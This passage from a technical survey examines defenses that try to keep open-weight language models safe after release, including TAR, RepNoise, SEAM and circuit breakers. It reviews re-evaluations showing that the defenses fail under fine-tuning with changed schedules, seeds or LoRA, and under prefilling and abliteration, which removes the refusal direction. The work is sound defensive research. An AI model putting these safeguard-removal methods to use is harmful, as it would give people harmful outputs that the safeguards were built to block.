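Constrained fine-tuning can also leave a model vulnerable to prefilling. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) took a Gemma 2 9B model that they had trained to go back and replace harmful passages in its own answers, and fine-tuned it with the constraint on 100 harmful examples. Prefilled harmful openings succeeded on 5.7% of HEx-PHI requests before this fine-tuning and 80.3% after it. Direct requests succeeded only 5.3% of the time after fine-tuning.

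This result is unsurprising given the multipliers, because beyond the fifth token the training data keeps most of its influence and can erase what the model had learned about recovering later in an answer. Constrained fine-tuning preserves the refusal at the start, which shallow alignment already provides. A service that offers both fine-tuning and prefilling would have to test them together. The evidence comes from a single model and from researchers with a competing method, whose own loss function held the prefilled ASR to 7.7%.

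### Replacing the fixed positions

Several later defenses keep the provider in charge of training but apply the limit in different places. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) limit how much fine-tuning can change the probabilities of particular tokens, wherever they occur in the answer. They compared a safety-trained Qwen model with its base version and listed the 50 tokens that safety training had made more likely, among them "cannot" and "but". Raising the probabilities of these tokens in the base model cut its ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect. With up to 10% harmful data in the fine-tuning set, their method kept ASR on HarmBench between 13.5% and 29.5%, depending on the setting.

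An and colleagues add a second reference model that is deliberately trained to be harmful. A token counts as harmful if this model assigns it a much higher probability than the aligned model does, and training largely ignores such tokens wherever they appear. This reduced ASR on HEx-PHI to between 1.8% and 3.9% with plain harmful examples, but ASR was still 40.9% to 75.4% when the harmful material was inside summaries. An and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use kinds of harm that the harmful reference model never learned. If the two reference models agreed completely, the method would reduce to constrained fine-tuning.

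*Shape it Up!* uses a guardrail model, a separate classifier that rates text as safe or unsafe, to score each training answer piece by piece. Where the score falls, the loss keeps the model close to the aligned version instead of training it on the text. The paper proves a bound on how harmful the fine-tuned model can become, but the bound loosens as the guardrail makes more mistakes. A customer who knows the method would therefore look for harmful text that the guardrail rates as safe.

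## Fine-tuning budgets when the attacker holds the weights

Someone who downloads a model can train it for as long as they like, on any data, and start again if they don't like the result. Papers on defenses built into the weights therefore have to state how much training those defenses should survive.

### What a budget includes

Fine-tuning changes a model in steps. At each step, the training program computes an update from a batch of examples and scales it by the learning rate. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, so

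$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

Training on 9,000 examples for three epochs in batches of eight takes 3,375 steps. A budget also includes restarts. An attacker can repeat a run with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples, and keep the best model.

A claim about an attacker's fine-tuning budget is incomplete if it gives only the number of examples, the number of steps, the learning rate, or the amount of computation. A few hundred steps at a high learning rate can change a model more than thousands at a low one, and 100 examples repeated many times can take as much computation as several thousand used once.

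Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the attacker also chooses the training budget second. A developer can prepare for longer attacks, but has to decide what budget to defend against before the attacker chooses one.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, turn this into a definition. An attack succeeds when the model's score on some measure of harmfulness, $g$, passes a threshold $\phi$ that the developer has set. The number of training steps needed is

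$$t^* = \min\{\,t : g(M_{\theta[t]}) > \phi\,\},$$

where $M_{\theta[t]}$ is the model after $t$ steps of the attacker's training. A defense is viable if $t^*$ is more than the attacker can afford in time or computing power. On this definition, a defense does not have to be unbreakable, only too expensive to break. The difficulty is that $t^*$ belongs to the most efficient attack available. A test in which one fine-tuning run fails after 1,000 steps does not show that $t^*$ is above 1,000, because a different learning rate or dataset might have succeeded after 200.

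### RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise, a defense by Rosati and colleagues, is based on evidence that ordinary safety training leaves harmful information in the model and only teaches the model to avoid using it, so a little fine-tuning brings the harmful behavior back. RepNoise tries to remove that information with a loss that raises the model's error on harmful answers, keeps its error on harmless text low, and pushes the activations that harmful text produces toward random noise. The threat model covers an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them, with no further intervention by the developer.

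Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, the undefended model scored between 0.72 and 0.74. The model defended with RepNoise rose from 0.05 to 0.12 or 0.13.

The other widely discussed defense is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR is adversarial training in which the adversary is a fine-tuning run. In its main application, it restricts knowledge that would help someone build weapons:

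1. An initial safeguard scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text.
2. The training program simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on hazardous data for 64 steps.
3. At several points along the simulated attack, it measures how well the safeguard is holding.
4. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would make less progress, while a second term preserves the model's other abilities.

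Steps 2 to 4 repeat 750 times. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim \mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after one of them, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resisting tampering and staying useful.

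The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error rise sharply during the first few simulated steps, after which the attacker recovered. They switched to a loss that keeps the model's predictions on hazardous text spread evenly over the vocabulary, and the simulated attacker then made no progress at any of the 64 steps. Simulating longer attacks during training also made the defended model resist for longer in testing, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing power.

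Tamirisa and colleagues describe their attacker fairly precisely. The attacker can change the weights in any way but has a limited computing budget, "such as fine-tuning for 500 steps". They explicitly exclude prompt-based attacks and test only fine-tuning, so their evidence doesn't cover ways of altering the weights without training.

The TAR model was tested for hazardous knowledge on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models protected by four other methods averaged between 61% and 66%.

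TAR did much less to protect refusals, which are the concern of deep safety alignment. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench was 63.9% for a TAR model and 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained model. Before fine-tuning, the TAR model had the higher ASR, at 31.4% against 14.7%.

### Small changes that overturned the results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested both defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Xiangyu Qi also led the 2024 paper on shallow alignment. The team used the original developers' released models and kept to the original threat models, which allowed only fine-tuning. They mostly changed details that an attacker would vary without thinking about it.

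| What changed | RepNoise | TAR (biology questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, five runs per attack | At two of three learning rates, the most harmful run nearly matched the undefended model | The best run of each of three attacks passed 60% accuracy; the original paper had reported two failures and one partial success of about 45% |
| Training software | With a standard trainer, as vulnerable as the undefended model | With a standard trainer, attacks were generally steadier and more successful |
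| Learning-rate schedule | Not varied | A gentler start and a gradual decline recovered most of the accuracy consistently |
| Format of the test question | Not varied | Accuracy of the first released model rose from about 25% to over 45% |
| Training data | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | Harmless biology text largely restored the accuracy |

The published figures were reproducible. The RepNoise figures came from code that always presented the training examples in the same order, so every repeat gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the original figure fell within the range of their results, but the defense failed in some runs.

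The training software mattered partly because the RepNoise code contained a mistake. It computed the attacker's loss on the question and the padding (filler tokens that make examples in a batch equally long) as well as on the answer, so part of the simulated attacker's training went into predicting filler. Qi and colleagues switched to Hugging Face's standard trainer and computed the loss on the answers alone. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to build the defense and run the attack.

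Changing the schedule is the most adaptive of these attacks because it came from studying how TAR works. Qi and colleagues saw enormous gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and they suspect that the oversized updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. If so, the defense resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, where the attack fails although the weakness remains. Their steadier schedule removed the initial spike in the loss and needed about as much computation as the original attack.

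RepNoise cannot have removed the information needed for harmful answers, because fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which contained none of that information, made the model give such answers again. The two sets of examples tested were not typical of ordinary fine-tuning, though. One taught the model to adopt an absolutely obedient persona, and earlier researchers had selected the other from a general dataset because it was especially likely to weaken safety. Each run also repeated its 100 examples 25 times, which took between a third and a half of the computation of the 10,000-example attack.

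Qi and colleagues also object to how the TAR results were averaged. The first version of the paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of them variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common, low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Both research teams found that LoRA largely broke the defense. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and two raise it to 68%. The mean is about 31%, which looks like a success, but any attacker who tries LoRA gets 68%. Qi and colleagues write that the failures matter more than the mean for a security claim.

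Qi and colleagues mainly advise developers to limit their claims to a well-defined threat model and test thoroughly within it. They compare this to the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer who claims protection against fine-tuning in general would have to search over learning rates, step counts, datasets, warm-up lengths and training methods, and one who cannot do that should state the range tested. They consider narrower claims worthwhile, for example that a safeguard survives fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data.

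### The reply from TAR's developers

Qi and colleagues consulted both original teams to check that they had implemented the methods correctly, and credit Rosati and his co-authors with noting that high learning rates could break RepNoise.

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a later version of the TAR paper. They found that the weakness to question format came from a dataset of supposedly harmless examples that contained a significant amount of hazardous biology. After they cleaned the data and retrained, the weakness disappeared, which Qi and colleagues confirmed on the new model.

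They also traced the effect of the random seed to a fault in a software library, which had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, their test attacks presented examples in orders already used to train the defense. Similar overlap between training and test attacks had made some image defenses look strong. After correcting the fault, they found the same variability at 1,000 steps that Qi and colleagues had reported, but consistent resistance across different orders up to 500 steps.

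The first version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and the revised version accordingly claims hundreds. The revised claim is easier to defend, and the accuracy Qi and colleagues recovered after 1,000 steps does not directly contradict it. Other parts of the criticism still apply. The revised paper reports averages over 26 attacks and three seeds, and acknowledges that resistance to LoRA and some learning rates remains uneven.

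The paper also does not justify the limit of 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that no attacker would use a significant fraction of the model's pretraining compute, since such an attacker could train a model without safeguards. But Qi and colleagues' estimates imply that 500 steps take around $4 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by a common rule of thumb takes roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations. An attacker who used 1% of that could run millions of steps.

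### Training for longer

Qi and colleagues showed that a fine-tuning attack can fail because of how it was run. Zloczower and colleagues then asked what happens when a defense works as intended but the attacker keeps fine-tuning. Their experiment applies the doubling test from image research to the number of fine-tuning steps.

The paper first surveys fifteen defenses, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorts them by intended effect. Anchoring defenses try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. Self-destruction defenses let it learn, but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model. The fifteen training objectives follow four patterns, which the paper calls loss templates, and each adds something to an ordinary loss that rewards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

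| Loss template | What the developer trains for | Examples | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | The model stays aligned when its weights or activations shift by a limited amount | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning | The attacker's training staying within that amount |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text carry no usable information | RepNoise | The activations that existed when the developer built the defense |
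| Look-ahead | The model is still safe, or already useless, after a short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The real attack resembling the simulated one |
| Coupling | Learning harmful answers damages ordinary abilities | SEAM, SDD | The link between the two surviving further training |

In the first template, for instance, the developer sets a limit on how far the model may shift, looks for the shift within that limit that most damages its alignment, and trains the model to stay aligned even then. This training does not cover larger shifts, and an attacker who keeps fine-tuning will eventually pass the limit. Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share this weakness, because each assumes a bounded attacker and nothing enforces those bounds after release.

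The experiment covered six defenses, Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. The researchers built each one into four open-weight models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They then fine-tuned every defended model and its undefended version on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates, which gave $6 \times 4 \times 3 = 72$ defended runs. At 21 points along each run they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a judge model that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to someone making the request.

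In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. These figures are changes in an average score, not attack success rates. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less informative than it seems, because a rise of only 0.022 is enough to be counted. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model, which suggests that many of these defenses delayed the attacker only briefly.

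One defense, vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA), did hold on one model, Zephyr. VAA gives extra training weight to the safety examples that a model is most likely to forget. Zephyr's harmfulness score with VAA did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues say they cannot tell whether VAA would survive a longer attack, because their three-epoch attack also had a finite budget.

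The team deliberately kept its attack simple, using one dataset and one objective throughout and not adapting to any defense, so that nobody could attribute the results to a cleverer attacker. A specialist would presumably do better. The results are less certain because the team ran each setting with a single seed, tested no information-removal defense, and built the defended models itself. It also used SAM-unlearning to preserve refusals, although the method was developed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, so that result is little evidence for or against its developers' own claim.

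### Measuring capability alongside harm

An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still competent. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could make a model strongly resistant to tampering by overwriting its weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. Readers therefore cannot tell from a low harmfulness score alone whether a model resisted the attack or was broken by the attack or the defense.

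Zloczower and colleagues therefore also gave each model 600 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning. The attacks had very different results at the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
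| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine failed outright, since the attacked model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make capability collapse, but the capability score fell by only 0.073 while harmfulness rose to 0.521. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacked model was somewhat harmful but had lost almost half its measured ability, so an attacker might reasonably prefer a smaller model with no safeguards.

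VAA's success on Zephyr looks less impressive given the capability lost. The undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 on capability, and the defended one scored 0.425 before any attack. This loss affects everyone who downloads the defended model, including those who would never misuse it.

A narrow measure of capability can hide the damage a defense does to a model. Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. When Qi and colleagues re-tested the updated TAR model, its MMLU score had fallen from 65.7% to 55.0%, a noticeable but tolerable loss. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a set of programming problems. The model often produced nonsense, even in reply to basic biology questions. It also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the requests in HEx-PHI, compared with 4.3% for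 the original model.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR keeps hazardous knowledge suppressed after an attack, the model's other knowledge is also poor. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge a risk to honest users, whose model could deteriorate if their training data happened to contain hazardous material.

### What a delay is worth

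Most of these defenses slow an attacker down, and how much that helps depends on the total compute an attack needs as well as the ratio by which the defense increases it. Raising the number of steps needed to remove a safeguard from 10 to 1,000 would be a hundredfold improvement, but Qi and colleagues estimate that 1,000 steps on the TAR model took about $9 \times 10^{17}$ operations. That is roughly 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip at peak speed, and perhaps a few times longer in practice.

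A safe's 15-minute rating is useful because an alarm may bring someone before the time runs out. When an attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model, nobody interrupts them, and the developer cannot use the extra time a defense adds to repair the copies already in circulation.

Making an attack unreliable does not add much to the attacker's budget either. If each run uses a budget of $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who repeats it with new seeds needs $C/p$ on average to succeed. A defense that makes three runs in four fail therefore quadruples the average budget, although a tester who ran the attack once would probably report that the defense held.

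Knowing the defense can further reduce the fine-tuning budget an attacker needs. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examines defenses that make harmful fine-tuning converge slowly, and proves, under certain assumptions about the network, that an adaptive attacker can efficiently undo any of them. The change that slows training is in the weights, so the attacker can reverse it and avoid the delay. These defenses still create some practical friction, because the attacker needs enough expertise and budget to carry out the reversal.

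A delay would have to be large to deter a capable attacker, who can switch to another open-weight model with weaker safeguards. Each fine-tuning step takes more compute on a larger model, so the same number of extra steps is a greater obstacle on a very large one. The experiments above used models of at most about 13 billion parameters.

A safeguard that only modestly delays its removal best protects people who are not trying to remove it. Someone who fine-tunes a model on company documents will stop when it performs well, so the safeguard only has to survive that much training. The evidence on this easier problem is mixed. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts and raised its economics score by five points, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when Qi and colleagues used harmless biology text and a learning rate ten times higher,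 most of the hazardous knowledge came back.

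## Attacks on open weights that need no fine-tuning

Someone who has downloaded a model may be able to get harmful answers without training it. Papers on tamper resistance often assume the attacker has the weights but test only fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues, who built TAR by training against simulated fine-tuning runs, assume an attacker with "unrestricted access" to the model and call any attack that directly modifies it a tampering attack, but in the same paragraph they limit their study to fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) uses "tampering" for any change to a model's weights or activations, so readers could easily expect a "tamper-resistant" model to withstand much more than TAR's developers tested.

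### SEAM and the self-destructing model

The same gap appears around SEAM, a self-destruction defense that Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) presented in *Self-Destructive Language Model*. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. Besides terms that preserve ordinary abilities and slow down harmful learning, the training objective includes the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

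$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}.$$

Minimizing this term pushes the gradients in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ on harmful data moves the weights by $-\eta g_a$, which changes the loss on harmless text by about $-\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b$. When the gradients oppose each other, this loss rises, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it learns harmful ones.

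In one test, Wang, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on kinds of harm that SEAM's training had left out. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 5.0 to 77.5 out of 100, and its average on four general tests fell from 51.6 to 48.9. The SEAM model scored 0.0 for harmfulness, but its average on the general tests fell from 50.9 to 26.6.

The SEAM paper also reports fine-tuning attacks aimed at the defense, which few papers in this area do. One attack added SEAM's loss with the sign reversed, to undo the coupling while the model learned harmful answers. Others ran at low learning rates for up to 50,000 steps. None of these produced a Llama-2 model that met the paper's definition of compromised, a harmfulness score above 10 with a general average above 30. Two of the four other models tested did meet it under ordinary fine-tuning. The 3B Llama 3 model reached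 a harmfulness score of 17.5 with a general average of 40.4, and the 8B model reached 12.6 with 35.5. Both harmfulness scores are far below those of the undefended models, which were about 78.

All of these attacks are forms of fine-tuning. An appendix reports an attack that does not use fine-tuning, which succeeded on 99% of requests against the undefended Llama-2-7B and 98% against SEAM.

### Two routes that skip training

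An attacker can avoid fine-tuning by prefilling, which leaves the weights unchanged. Another method, used in the appendix, is what practitioners call abliteration. A model's tendency to refuse depends heavily on a single direction in its activations, a pattern of internal numbers that is strong when the model is about to decline. An attacker with the weights can estimate that direction and edit the model to stop using it.

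Abliteration removes the model's refusal behavior but teaches it nothing new, so it relies on harmful knowledge the model already has from pretraining. It also takes no step along $g_a$, so it never triggers SEAM's self-destruction.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested prefilling and abliteration on models protected with TAR or SEAM. They built the defenses into Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and into Qwen and Gemma models of one to two billion. For prefilling, they used one fixed opening. For abliteration, they tried up to 96 variants of the edit, changing where and how strongly they applied it. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B.

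| Test requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
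| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% |

Kuo and colleagues summarize their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The starting figure doesn't fit TAR on HarmBench, where 29% of requests succeeded without any attack. Tamirisa and colleagues measured a similar rate, 31.4%, for their own TAR refusal model before any tampering.

TAR looks much stronger than SEAM on the Llama models, but not on Gemma, where abliteration raised the ASR from 5% to 76% for TAR and from 7% to 80% for SEAM. TAR also lowered the 8B Llama model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, and a weaker model may write fewer answers that a judge counts as harmful. Abliteration itself did little damage, as a single edit applied to every input lowered SEAM's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

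The prefilling results are less informative about the defenses because the attack was weak. On AdvBench, the fixed opening succeeded 10% of the time against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Bach and colleagues reached 90.1% on the same model with AdvBench's standard openings and human raters. Even so, the fixed opening raised SEAM's ASR on Qwen from 1% to 34%, and to 63% when combined with abliteration.

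*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a shorter version of the study presented at ICML 2026, concludes that current open-weight defenses "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Abliteration removes refusals wherever they would occur in the answer, so it might still jailbreak a model that could recover from a long harmful opening. Prefilling is the attack that tests depth, and it had only a modest effect on the 8B models in this study.

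### Counting the best of 96 attempts

Kuo and colleagues count abliteration as successful on a request if any of the 96 variants gets a harmful answer. This is the worst-case count from the 2019 checklist, applied to variants of a single attack. It is a fair measure of what someone running the model at home could get, since they can read all the answers and keep the useful one. But it is not the ASR of any one edited model, and the no-attack column was not computed by searching over variants.

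Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm over 96 independent harmless answers to one request is $1-0.99^{96}\approx 0.62$. The real chance is smaller because the answers come from similar edits and are not independent, but the paper does not measure it.

In the budget experiments, Kuo and colleagues measured how much the search contributes by comparing the full search with variants they had picked in advance on a separate set of requests.

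| Test requests | Defense | Best 1 variant | Best 5 | Best 10 | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 58% | 69% | 70% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 6% | 14% | 15% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 84% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 30% | 47% | 52% | 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 8% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 40% | 56% | 61% | 77% |

Ten chosen variants recovered 85% of the full search's success on average, and 20 random variants recovered about two-thirds of it on the 8B models. One or a few edits are enough against SEAM. Against TAR on BeaverTails, the best single variant reached 6%, compared with 5% with no attack, so nearly all of the increase there comes from having many tries.

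The main results give 33% for TAR on HarmBench and the budget results give 77%, although the paper describes both as the outcome of the same 96-variant search and does not explain the difference. The 33% cannot come from the search that the budget results describe, because five random variants already reach 52% there and adding variants can't lower the score. It is close to the 30% that a single random variant gets, so TAR may have been scored differently on HarmBench for the main table. The 77% is consistent with the figures around it, but until the team explains the discrepancy, neither number reliably shows how well TAR resists abliteration on HarmBench. The two AdvBench figures for TAR, 62% and 68%, also disagree, while SEAM's figures on the 8B model match throughout.

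### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates an attack during training. It abliterates a copy of the model, choosing the edit that makes harmful answers most likely, then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy gets worse at producing them. A second loss term preserves ordinary answers.

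On Gemma, ART lowered abliteration's ASR from 80% to 64% for a SEAM model and from 76% to 55% for a TAR model, roughly the 10 to 20 points the paper claims. The drop was larger on a model with no other defense, from 93% to 49%, but that model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Another experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, compared abliteration with fine-tuning on a dataset that was 10% harmful.

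| Defense | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART by itself did nothing against fine-tuning, and the best combination still failed on two-thirds of requests under abliteration. These rates may also overstate how well ART works, because the test used the same kind of attack as the training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes adversarial training for tamper resistance in general because each method trains against only a narrow class of attacks.

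The table also raises doubts about the rebuilt defenses. Abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests in this table and on 26% in the main results. The team used a different judge and a different set of requests, which may explain the gap. SEAM gave almost no protection against fine-tuning, although its developers had reported harmfulness scores below 10 on Llama-2 with up to 20% harmful data. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM with a different dataset and model, so their version may be weaker. Even in the developers' own tests, though, abliteration succeeded against SEAM 98% of the time.

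*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also from ICML 2026, supports the broader finding with a partly different set of models: Qwen3.5-9B, a Llama-3.2-1B model with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into pretraining. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other suppressed the refusal direction in the model's activations. Harmful answers rose substantially under these attacks. The study notes that people who host a model themselves may never need to change its weights to get harmful answers, and it recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before release.

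### A broken claim or a narrow one

Whether these results refute the original papers depends on how a reader interprets their claims. If an attack must stay within the stated threat model, abliteration cannot refute a claim about fine-tuning. TAR's abstract says that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", which an attack without fine-tuning does not contradict. Qi and colleagues' attacks on RepNoise do count as a refutation under this rule, because they succeeded using fine-tuning.

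Both papers also make broader claims, some of which abliteration contradicts. Tamirisa and colleagues define a safeguard as tamper-resistant if it holds up "across a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks", where an attack is anything a compute-limited attacker can do to turn the released weights into new ones. Abliteration fits that definition of an attack and takes less compute than 500 training steps. Wang, Zhu and Wang claim in their abstract that SEAM creates "a no-win situation for adversaries", but in their appendix they describe an adversary who succeeds 98% of the time.

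A defender could answer that both papers state the restriction to fine-tuning, so nobody was misled. But this restriction differs in kind from the ones image researchers used. A cap of 0.031 on pixel changes limits what the attacker may produce and allows any method of producing it. "Fine-tuning only" limits the method and leaves the attacker with full access to the weights, and no real circumstance keeps a person who has the weights from using a different method. The cost of removing a safeguard is therefore the cost of the cheapest method that works:

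$$C=\min\big(C_{\text{fine-tuning}},\;C_{\text{abliteration}},\;C_{\text{prefilling}},\;\dots\big).$$

A defense that raises only the first term doesn't change $C$ if another term was already smaller. These results mostly show that the claims about TAR and SEAM were narrower than "tamper-resistant" suggests. Against a malicious downloader, the attacker both papers describe, this narrower protection helps little until other defenses cover the easier attacks.

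Resistance to fine-tuning is more useful in two other situations. First, it helps people who would otherwise weaken a model's refusals by accident during ordinary fine-tuning. These users don't need protection from abliteration, which is always deliberate. Second, TAR is mainly meant to suppress hazardous knowledge, and removing a refusal does not by itself restore knowledge that the model can no longer use. Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration only on refusals, so TAR's results on hazardous biology remain untested against it.

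## Circuit breakers and other representation-level methods

Representation-level defenses work on the same activations that abliteration targets, either changing them through training or reading them while the model runs. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known method, circuit breaking, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as an alternative to refusal training and to training against specific attacks. They reason that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, but every harmful answer depends on internal states that generate harmful text. A defense tied to those states should therefore work whatever the prompt, and however far into the answer the states appear.

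### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues mainly tested one version of circuit breaking, representation rerouting, which uses two sets of training text:

- The circuit breaker set should trigger the defense. A language model without safety training wrote its harmful requests and answers, and the researchers dropped any that closely resembled HarmBench's.
- The retain set should leave the model unchanged. It holds ordinary conversations, a collection designed to catch exaggerated refusals and, for Llama-3, extra examples of refusals.

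A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests, so those requests rarely produce the internal states the defense targets. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted many of the requests from the harmful training examples and kept the harmful answers. The model then processes harmful text as if something had already bypassed its refusal.

Training compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other has a small set of trainable parameters added to it. Both read the same text, and the training program compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Let $a$ be the frozen copy's activations and $a'$ the trained copy's. For text $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set and $x_r$ from the retain set, the two losses are

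$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\!\big(0,\;\cos(a(x_s),a'(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\big\|a(x_r)-a'(x_r)\big\|_2 .$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_s$ turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$, penalizes any change on ordinary text. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

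$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses. It took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead of a harmful answer. The later layers receive activations unlike those they learned to process, and the output often turns into gibberish. Prefix recovery instead trains the model to write a refusal. When Zou and colleagues prefilled a harmful opening, the trained Llama-3 model's activations diverged from the original model's while it was still processing the opening. The defense can therefore act on harmful text that the attacker supplied, but the reported ASR depends on how the judge scores the resulting gibberish.

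### The original tests

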